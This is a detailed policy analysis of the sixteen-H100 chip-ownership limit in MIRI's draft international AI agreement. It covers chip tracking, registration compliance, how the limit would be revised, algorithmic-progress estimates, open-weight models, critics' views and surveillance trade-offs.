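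The government could choose among several methods, including audits at the buyer's site and signals that show roughly where a chip is. The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him they could do the tracking, though not in writing. Eastland reports that NVIDIA has since announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track where their chips are.

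Tracking chips for export control is also easier than enforcing MIRI's limit of sixteen chips. Elizabeth Warren, a senator who supports the bill, wants to know which country a chip is in, whereas an official enforcing the limit would have to know which building it is in and how many others are there. Audits could establish this, but Rehman, who stresses that she has no legal experience, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" ones. Owners who know when the auditors are coming can move chips out beforehand. The objection is stronger for small clusters, because their owners have fewer chips to move.

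### How many owners would register

Mandatory reporting has the top rating at every size above a single chip, but it works only if people obey, and nobody has tested whether owners of AI chips would. Gun registration in New York offers a comparison with recorded figures. In 2013 the state banned sales of many semi-automatic weapons that it classed as assault weapons, and required existing owners to register theirs by April 2014. State Police figures released in 2015, after a lawsuit, showed that about 24,000 people had registered about 44,500 weapons.

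The firearms industry's trade association had estimated that the state had about a million such weapons, which would mean that owners registered around 4 percent of them. The estimate is uncertain and comes from an opponent of the law, but even if the true number was only 250,000, owners registered fewer than one in five. Some owners complied instead by altering their weapons or selling them out of state.

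Compliance with a chip register could be much better than with the New York gun law. Many gun owners objected to that law on principle, and some county sheriffs declined to enforce it. Most holders of covered clusters are organisations with accounts, lawyers and employees who might report them, and a university has little to gain by risking prosecution over three servers. Chip sales are also better documented than the sales of many older guns were.

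However, New Yorkers who registered their weapons could keep them at home, while an owner who declared a covered cluster would usually have to give up possession of it. An individual with a room full of gaming cards would therefore have a stronger reason not to declare them than most gun owners had. A university would have less reason to hide its servers, since its purchasing office already has the invoices and it could move the servers to its own declared data centre.

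## How the limit would be changed over time

MIRI's drafts let an agency change the limit, so a laboratory that lawfully keeps sixteen H100s could be over it a year later without buying more chips. Both drafts allow quick emergency changes, but they differ on who could keep those changes in force.

### Who could change the number

In the November 2025 report, the Director-General, who heads the Coalition Technical Body, may immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, which would require both the United States and China to agree.

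The report is less clear about non-urgent changes. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" them, which suggests nothing happens until the council agrees. Under Article XIV, the body may make them subject to a veto, which suggests they take effect unless a member objects. The difference would matter if one of the two governments didn't respond.

MIRI's online draft gives its Director-General the same thirty-day power, but a fifteen-member council decides what happens afterwards. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five seats, and elected countries hold the other ten. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to set the limit for every country in the treaty.

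This makes it easier to raise or lower the limit. Neither the United States nor China could block a reduction alone, but a group of governments that wanted more freedom for their own companies could also raise the limit over American and Chinese objections. The November procedure makes any lasting change difficult. Scher and colleagues count this as a strength, because the agreement could withstand short-term pressure to relax its thresholds. But a veto can also block a reduction. If training methods keep improving, sixteen chips can do more every year, so the limit would in effect loosen while the council was deadlocked.

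The November rules also make it hard to change whichever limit the council approved last. If both governments accepted a cut to eight during a scare that turned out to be a false alarm, either could then keep the limit at eight for as long as it liked by refusing to raise it, because approved reductions don't expire. The emergency power wouldn't help, since the Director-General could hardly argue that leaving the limit low for another month was a security risk.

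Other countries could recommend amendments to the November agreement, but the council would not have to adopt them. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which asked experts about 98 statements, disagreed about what role training compute should play in such thresholds but generally agreed that several stakeholders should set them. A council of two governments is a narrow version of that. Both drafts also schedule a conference of all members every three years, which Scher and colleagues concede may be too slow for AI.

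### Evidence for a change, and notice to owners

Article XIII lets the agency test models from declared training runs to judge whether its limits still make sense. The tests would measure how much ability a given amount of training produces. However, the November report allows only approved techniques in runs above the Monitored Threshold, so a method discovered in secret would not show up in the results. Gains from better training data or new ways of prompting an old model might show up.

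Owners get 120 days to move their chips when the agreement begins, but neither draft gives them a set period after a later change. If an emergency order lowered the limit to eight, a laboratory with two H100 servers would have to give 14 days' notice before moving them, so they would reach a monitored building about halfway through the order's 30 days. If the council then let the order lapse, the laboratory could give another 14 days' notice and bring them back. Negotiators could avoid this by having an emergency order require owners to declare the newly covered chips and stop training on them, but not to move them until the council approved the lower limit.

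### Why the number would tend to fall

The threefold yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given ability, which Scher and colleagues cite, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They start from a known formula for how well a language model predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error, N its number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the error that remains however large the model is, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assume that, as methods improve, a model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has:

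N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement, estimated from published models. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two rates add. If training compute falls threefold each year, g + h is about 1.1.

If a model takes 10^24 FLOP to train this year and a third of that next year, sixteen H100s could train it in eight months instead of two years. To keep the training time at two years, the agency would have to cut the limit by two-thirds each year the trend continued, from 16 H100-equivalents to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. An ordinary server with eight H100s would be over the limit after the first year, a single B200 after the second and a single H100 after the third. Appendix D's timetable, which leaves out single H100s, would then have to include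 them.

Other estimates of the rate vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay revised in February 2026, lists three that imply a fall of roughly three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's estimate from December 2025 is about sixfold, but it is highly uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall at 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. The table applies these rates to a starting limit of sixteen. Its last column shows when the limit would equal one GeForce RTX 5090, which counts as 0.42 H100-equivalents.

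| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Equal to one RTX 5090 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.3 years |
| 6-fold | 2.7 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 2 years |
| 16-fold | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 16 months |
| 60-fold | 0.27 | 0.004 | 0.00007 | 11 months |

The higher figures differ partly in what they measure. Ho and colleagues used data from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, while MIRI includes post-training and measures how little computing later developers need to match an ability that someone has already reached. This would matter to an agency because an unmonitored owner could copy the more efficient methods. But the figures may be too high, because developers may have tuned newer models to the tests or the test questions may have leaked into the training data. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer,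 which moves some of the computing from training to use.

Even the lower estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. Still, every rate in the table lowers the limit to one gaming card within about three and a half years, and faster gaming cards would shorten that a little.

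At that point the limit would lose one of the main attractions of rules based on computing power. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains that such rules let regulators single out potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers. It also names algorithmic change as one of the approach's weaknesses.

The limit could also be out of date when the agreement begins. If governments adopted it three years after the report and methods had improved threefold each year, sixteen H100s could do as much as 432 could with 2025 methods. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives progress before the start date as one reason for cautious training thresholds. Scher and colleagues say their thresholds leave a buffer, but not how many years of progress it would absorb,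 so negotiators would have to recalculate the starting limit.

### Restricting research to keep the limit where it is

Scher and colleagues propose to stop methods from improving. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips. If the restrictions worked perfectly, the compute needed for a given ability would stop falling, and the limit could stay at sixteen.

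They write that they are "not excited" about restricting research and that doing so is normally a bad idea. Their main reason for proposing it anyway is that, if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think trying to would certainly not be morally desirable. Under their plan, governments would restrict the work of thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of specialists so that nobody has to inspect everyone else's computers.

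### Whether the limit could stand without the research ban

Without the research ban, the limit could probably work for a few years but not for decades. If the agency left it at sixteen and methods improved threefold a year, a run that takes two years today would take eight months if started a year from now, 81 days if started in two years and 27 days if started in three. An owner who waited about nine months for better methods before starting would finish about 20 months from now, sooner than one who started immediately. If the agency lowered the limit each year instead, it would soon be regulating household computers.

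A cap on computing power might slow research somewhat even without a ban. In the comments on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, one reader argues that most algorithmic advances would not have happened if computing had stayed as expensive as it once was, because researchers find them through trial and error, which requires cheap computing. The argument is informal and has no measurements behind it, but it is plausible, and it means that the table may overstate how fast the limit would fall under an agreement that already prohibits large training runs. The discussion also includes the concession that hardware restrictions will not be enough if the world waits long enough.

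How long the limit must stay above one RTX 5090 depends on the length of the halt, which Scher and colleagues say could last decades. To stay above that level for thirty years, the limit could fall by a factor of only about 1.13 a year, so progress that now takes one year would have to take about nine. For a ten-year halt, the same progress would have to take about three years, which seems much more achievable.

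The wording of Article VIII may be too loose for the longer halt. The November version covers only improvements that would "dramatically reduce" the computing needed. A 10 percent gain in efficiency is not dramatic, but twelve such gains in a year would raise efficiency slightly more than threefold. The online draft is stricter: it restricts any improvement in efficiency and explicitly includes training methods for consumer hardware. The November version would leave researchers freer, but the agency would probably have to lower the ownership limit more often.

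The drafts also leave a gap around training data. Epoch AI suggests that most of the gains people call algorithmic progress may come from higher-quality data. The drafts' definition of training methods includes selecting and generating data, but a publisher that produces a large set of well-explained mathematics problems for students is hardly doing AI research. Someone below the limit could train on that set without asking anyone's permission.

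Sudden discoveries are even harder to plan for. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would justify cutting the limit from 16 to 2.2 H100-equivalents, less than one B200. The thirty-day emergency power suits this situation, but the Director-General could use it only after learning of the discovery. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with common hardware could work unnoticed on an entirely different kind of AI. No realistic ownership limit would stop that work if it needed little computing power.

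### Strong models that anyone can download

Neither a research ban nor an ownership limit would take back open-weight models, which anyone can already download. Running a model takes far less memory than training it. At one byte per parameter, the limit's 1,280 gigabytes would hold a model with almost 1.3 trillion parameters, though the text being processed also needs some room. Many developers compress their models to half a byte per parameter, which roughly doubles the size that fits. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, would take up about half of that memory uncompressed and a quarter compressed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B would fit on one H100 when compressed. An owner who stays under the limit could therefore run all but very large open-weight models released in 2026.

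That owner would also break none of the training rules, because running a model doesn't change its parameters. They could even look for ways to make the model more useful, because the drafts' definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting, and Article VIII in the November version mentions only training methods. However, in their notes on that article, Scher and colleagues also discuss restricting advances in inference, so the text and the notes would need to be made consistent.

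How much this matters depends on what the models can do. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. Models, including those anyone can download, have since become considerably better at programming and research, so that judgement needs rechecking. If a downloadable model could do useful AI research, people could run it on hardware below the limit to look for training methods that need less computing power. If they found such methods, the limit would be too high. The research ban would also be harder to enforce, because the research could be done by a program running in somebody's office.

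Lowering the limit would not solve this. A compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 336 gigabytes, which fits in a single Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory. To stop people from running a model of that size, the agency would have to regulate desktop computers, which Scher and colleagues want to avoid.

Scher and colleagues concede that if a model could cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures. Their draft isn't designed for that. One of its methods for monitored buildings is to slow the connections between chips, which hampers training much more than running a model, so it helps only if running the model is safe. Some AI companies already check whether their customers are trying to make biological weapons, but nobody checks this when people run a downloaded model on their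 own machines. Scher and colleagues therefore want the halt to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model.

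## Whether so low a limit is justified

Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would have serious drawbacks. The world would forgo some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and companies and investors would lose money. Verification could also expose secrets and give governments powers they might abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence could end in human extinction. Some of their critics share that fear but doubt that preventing extinction requires supervising people with as few as seventeen chips.

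### A ten percent chance of extinction

MIRI's leaders expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques, but the case for the agreement doesn't depend on that. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI causes extinction at around 10 percent, and argue that even this is unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Governments already impose strict rules, for example on nuclear power, to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

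The burden on owners looks light compared with extinction. They keep their chips and can use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues don't consider very onerous. The rule doesn't cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues describe their plan as permissive. A stricter agreement would dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them, so a country that later broke it might need a decade or more to rebuild.

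This argument supports having an agreement, but it doesn't show that the limit should be 16 chips. That depends on how much safer the world would be with a limit of 16 than with a limit of, say, 1,000. To use invented numbers, suppose the lower limit reduced the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives on average, which could easily justify inconveniencing a few thousand owners. But suppose also that the agreement as a whole would cut the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent, and that the lower limit made governments one percentage point less likely to adopt it. That would raise the chance of extinction by one in 2,000, which is 50 times the reduction from the lower limit. Nobody appears to have estimated the real numbers.

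### What the reviewers objected to

Collier, reviewing the book for *Asterisk* magazine in *More Was Possible*, contrasts the limit of eight GPUs with the tens of thousands that developers use for a leading model. She worries about superintelligence herself, but reports that mainstream AI safety organisations think such policies would be impossible to implement, and would ruin the world economy if they were implemented.

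Collier thinks the proposal follows from a belief in "fast takeoff", in which AI goes rapidly from below human ability to far above it. If that happens, people get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe, and a system that can improve its own code may not need much hardware. If progress is more continuous, researchers can learn from weaker systems and correct their mistakes. Governments could then start with a high limit and lower it if they saw signs of danger. In response to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky said that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, but Collier disagrees.

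Even if progress were gradual, Scher and colleagues would have a reason for caution, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. But gradual progress would weaken the case for a very low limit, because tests of each new model would give some warning. The economic objection applies mainly to the ban on large training runs. Companies could keep serving customers with existing models from monitored buildings, and people with a few dozen chips account for a small part of the economy.

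*Book Review*, in the AI publication Transformer, calls the remedies "so draconian" but finds them understandable given what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. It objects that the two don't explain why policymakers should choose these measures or why other proposals would fail. Two months later, Scher and colleagues partly answered this objection in a report that argues against shorter pauses and against relying on defensive technology. They say much less about what a limit of 1,000 chips would fail to prevent.

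### Whether chips are like uranium

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj rejects the comparison that supporters of chip controls often draw with uranium, which governments have tracked for decades. He says he played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips. Large quantities of uranium, he argues, have two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can check that a power station makes only electricity without knowing what its customers do with it. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, so inspectors looking for dangerous uses have to see what people are doing with the chips.

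He spent months looking for a technical method that would identify only the dangerous uses and preserve everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. He still considers some export controls and customer checks justifiable, but objects that stricter controls carry greater risks.

His failure to find a method is evidence, given his expertise, but MIRI's agreement requires less than he was looking for. Inspectors mainly need to know whether chips are training a large model or running an existing one. They can slow the connections between chips, which hampers training, without reading anyone's conversations. Owners who wanted to train a model above the Monitored Threshold would lose more privacy, because inspectors would see their code and data.

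Commenters on Astral Codex Ten made a related objection. One wrote that AI chips are only "somewhat optimized versions of things billions of consumers already own". Another, who built a home computer from old server parts, would accept rules only for hardware that needs more power than an ordinary 120-volt outlet can supply, and only if the rules never came to cover home machines as technology improved.

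MIRI's limit easily passes the first part of this test, since an outlet's 1.8 kilowatts can run only two H100s. With B200s, which draw about 1,000 watts each, the same outlet could power about four H100-equivalents. Chips would have to become about four times as efficient as the B200 before one outlet could power a covered cluster. That could happen during a long halt, so a fixed limit of sixteen H100-equivalents might eventually fail the second part.

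Other commenters replied that the law routinely draws arbitrary lines, and that a regulator can leave a safety margin. The line between AI chips and gaming cards is usable but not sharp. Epoch AI counts NVIDIA's flagship AI chips separately from its gaming cards, though it notes that some AI practitioners use gaming cards. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds that some gaming cards can replace data-centre chips for certain demanding work. MIRI's limit depends less on this distinction because it counts total speed, but counting total speed also means the limit can cover an animation studio.

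### Scott Alexander's defence of Plan A

In July 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered people who had called Plan A's chip rules a "global panopticon". He distinguishes between the direct burden of a regulation and the harm done by enforcing it. He guesses that the direct burden would be to make chips a few percent more expensive, while the price of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year. His example of harm from enforcement is the American ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches.

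He expects chip rules to work more like the rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacists record each sale in a database. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms and occasional shortages, but he doesn't think this has made the United States Orwellian. He suggests that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries, ranked by how annoying their regulation is. In a footnote, he says that he first estimated a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, and that a chip expert he consulted estimated one from the 20th to the 95th.

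Nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which even the Chinese government couldn't do secretly. Plan A contemplates special measures if consumer hardware production doubles, but at current growth these would not be needed until the mid-2030s.

Alexander concedes more about open-weight models. Plan A would stop companies from training new ones after 2030, which he calls a genuine cost to freedom, but nobody would search computers for existing ones. Companies would instead have to publish their research, so that anyone with enough computing power could build a comparable model. He worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban without requiring companies to publish.

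### Whether his defence applies to sixteen chips

A phone or laptop is even further below MIRI's limit than a gaming computer. Both plans would begin with the same few chip factories, and both assume that governments will act only after they have recognised the danger. MIRI's drafts would let people keep existing open-weight models, but the cap on training would prevent anyone from releasing a new one trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

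The comparison with medicines is less convincing for a limit of sixteen. Alexander expects chip rules to be easy to enforce because there are few factories and large companies own them. But MIRI's limit would also cover university groups and small businesses, possibly thousands of them. Scher and colleagues rate sting operations and black-market monitoring among the most useful methods for finding such small clusters, and these are closer to drug enforcement than to factory inspections. Alexander also reassures readers that a device costing less than $40,000, his price for an H100, doesn't contain a chip of this kind, but someone with many cheaper gaming cards could still exceed the limit.

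In one respect, MIRI's rule is more lenient than the rules for medicines. A pharmacist records even one packet of Xanax, while an owner below the limit doesn't have to register existing chips.

Alexander also argues that nobody called the Trump administration's chip rule of January 2026 dystopian. But the rule's conditions apply only to licences for exports to China or Macau, as Compute Law Blog explains, and don't affect a university in Texas that buys H200s from an American dealer. CNAS (2026) calculates that the rule could let China acquire the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, so it mainly sets conditions for allowing more sales. The lack of objections to it is therefore weak evidence that people would accept limits on domestic ownership.

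thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects superintelligence soon but writes that anyone who doesn't should reject Plan A and say so plainly. That advice applies at least as strongly to a limit of sixteen, which has no purpose without the danger it is meant to prevent.

### Privacy in monitored data centres

Most people would never own enough chips to exceed any of these limits, but they use AI that runs in data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, warns that governments could read almost everything people ask AI, through taps on the optical cables. The AI Futures Project expects the whole economy to depend on AI by then, so the taps would expose business plans and political strategies as well as private conversations.

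Plan A promises "zero data retention" for some consumers, meaning AI companies would not store their conversations. According to the critique, the plan allows this for at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Up to 100 million more could run with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion with none. If all three groups reached their maximum, the full guarantee would cover about a millionth of the total. A government could also abandon the promise and keep the taps.

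One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work with far more private use. He also wrote that, of the plans his group compares, only MIRI's Plan S could seriously be considered less worrying on surveillance. This is plausible, because a halt would leave AI less capable, so people would probably entrust less of their lives to it.

MIRI's ownership limit also affects how much people can do in private. Someone with sixteen H100s could run most existing open-weight models without being monitored. With a limit of 1,000, a university or newspaper could offer many people unmonitored use of such models. Anyone who worries about surveillance in data centres therefore has a reason to want a higher limit, even if they will never own an AI chip.

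### Alternatives to a low limit

The table compares MIRI's limit with three other approaches.

| Approach | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 16 H100-equivalents | Most single clusters that could reach 10^24 FLOP within two years | Owners who hide their chips; small holdings linked in secret |
| Limit of 1,000 | Large companies and dedicated AI data centres | Prohibited runs on a few hundred chips |
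| Rules on AI developers alone | Training by known companies | Secret projects, new developers and countries without such rules |
| Built-in monitoring | Prohibited use of equipped chips, wherever they are | Older chips, and chips whose owners defeat the mechanism |

A limit of 1,000 would exempt most small owners, including all nine of the Australian research institutions that Kitaeff and colleagues listed. It is also closer to what governments have considered. A draft American export rule, which the government withdrew in 2026, would have applied its lightest tier to shipments of up to 1,000 GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. That is more than 2,000 H100-equivalents. Even so, an article from Fudan University in Shanghai objected that the rule would draw scattered small buyers into a comprehensive American regulatory network.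 If a tier that high provoked this complaint, a limit of sixteen could be harder still to negotiate, although a treaty China had helped write might seem less objectionable than an American rule.

However, an unmonitored owner of 1,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP, ten times the Strict Threshold, in about four months. A high limit would also make it easier to hide a large project among lawful holdings. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A aims to have about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power declared. There were 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so the remaining 1 percent would be 150,000. With a limit of 1,000, a government could spread these over 150 sites that each looked lawful, but with a limit of sixteen it would need more than 9,000 sites, and far more people would have to keep the secret.

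If the rules applied only to developers, governments wouldn't have to search for chips. A government could license the leading companies, inspect their training runs and leave everyone else's hardware alone. This could work well as domestic regulation, since few organisations can afford a leading model and most of them are well known. It would be a weak basis for an international ban, because neither China nor the United States could tell whether the other had a secret project. It also matters which countries take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

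### Chips with built-in monitoring

Chips could also have built-in monitoring, so that owners wouldn't have to move them. The United Nations describes such changes to chip design as one of two ways to verify how AI developers use computing power, alongside controls on where the hardware goes. A chip might prove its location, report what kind of work it is doing or run only with authorisation.

Scher and colleagues base their timetable on a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne and two co-authors. Aarne's team estimated that developers would need two to five years to make mechanisms secure against a capable state that cheats in secret but would suffer if caught, though less secure versions might be ready within months. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since the report, so they expected the work to take two to five more years. They hope that adding the mechanisms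 to existing chips would take another one or two years if authorities already knew where the chips were. On that schedule, built-in monitoring could replace monitored buildings between late 2028 and late 2032.

The clearest progress since 2024 has been in checking where chips are. Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reports that the US government's July 2025 plan endorsed location checks to enforce export controls, and NVIDIA has since announced tracking software for some foreign cloud companies. A chip's location doesn't show whether it is training a prohibited model, and the harder work of checking that seems to be behind schedule. According to Friedman, Plan A's own assessment lists core tasks, such as large-scale monitoring and protection against side channels through which information can leak, as not started or not on track. Alexander acknowledges that cruder kill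 switches may have to suffice at first.

If built-in monitoring worked, regulators might not need an ownership limit at all. A small company could then keep three servers in its office, so companies that need their servers on site might prefer monitoring to a limit. But regulators could also supervise a single H100, which MIRI's limit leaves alone. Some commenters on Astral Codex Ten fear this. One chose his graphics cards and operating system to avoid manufacturers' restrictions and would hate to have such controls on his own computer. People like him might prefer a limit of sixteen.

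### Could small clusters become dangerous?

Defenders of a low limit expect better methods to make small clusters more powerful, and the computing needed for a given ability does fall each year. Critics can point to the limited success of training on scattered hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, even with specialised AI chips. But this is weaker evidence about sixteen H100s in one room, because they don't have to exchange data over the internet.

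One commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that a model trained at home will never compare with one from a giant data centre, even with better algorithms. That is reassuring under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which companies slowly continue to build stronger models, but less so under MIRI's agreement, because the largest models would stop improving and someone with a small cluster and better methods could eventually overtake them. Another commenter points out that hardware restrictions would give developers a new reason to look for ways to get more out of less hardware. MIRI's plan therefore depends more on the research ban succeeding than Plan A does.

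### Would monitoring stop at clusters?

Scher and colleagues object on moral grounds to monitoring consumer computers, but their objection wouldn't bind the officials who later ran the agreement. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten predicts that chipmakers would design a chip just below the threshold, that it would become the cheapest way to train AI, and that regulators would widen the rule until it covered almost every computer.

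Export controls on AI chips have already led to workarounds and tighter rules. After the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, NVIDIA sold versions of its chips there with connections slow enough to fall outside the rule. The government widened the rule a year later, and it then covered a gaming card, the RTX 4090. NVIDIA responded with a slightly slower version of the card for China.

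The expansion stopped there, and IAPS describes consumer GPUs as still largely exempt. The Trump administration also relaxed chip rules, rescinding its predecessor's country caps and withdrawing its own draft, but it wanted to sell more chips abroad. A government that believed a few gaming computers could cause human extinction would have a much stronger reason to keep expanding its controls, so the risk of expansion may be greater than the history of export rules suggests.

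### Would the state be the greater danger?

Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is the more authoritarian one. If a company built a superintelligence that did what it was told, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. thedavidsj instead fears that whoever controlled the world's chips would have enormous power and, at a time when democracies are weakening, could use it to make their rule permanent. He thinks the result could be worse than extinction because it could involve vast suffering.

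Séb Krier, who has worked for the British government, makes the same objection to *AI 2040*. He argues that the worst abuses of the past mostly came from states rather than businesses, and that Plan A's verification is designed to catch governments that break the deal, not those that abuse it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the plan's authors, replies that the American government can already look inside data centres and take control of an AI company, and that Plan A would let the public and other countries see what that government sees.

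MIRI can't rely on that answer as much. Its draft gives most of the information to the Coalition Technical Body and to the American and Chinese governments, and Scher and colleagues mention transparency only as a possible safeguard. They also suggest multilateral controls, but the two governments might agree to ignore each other's abuses at home. A commenter on the critique of the AI Futures Project's plan similarly argues that the parties to any such deal can always choose a version that gives themselves more power. He still thinks only Plan S could avoid this, because it would keep anyone from having the most powerful AI.

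History is little help in judging which danger is greater. States have often repressed their people, but nobody has ever controlled a superintelligence. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities without governing the countries they visit, though monitoring these facilities doesn't show them what ordinary people do.

The choice between a limit of 16 chips and one of 1,000 matters much more to worries about intrusive policing than to worries about permanent dictatorship. Most AI chips are in large data centres, which a government would supervise under either limit. Lowering the limit to 16 would add little to its control over the world's computing power, but would give officials a reason to search many more offices and laboratories. A warrant requirement would help protect against intrusive searches, but it wouldn't stop a government from misusing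 the data centres it supervised.
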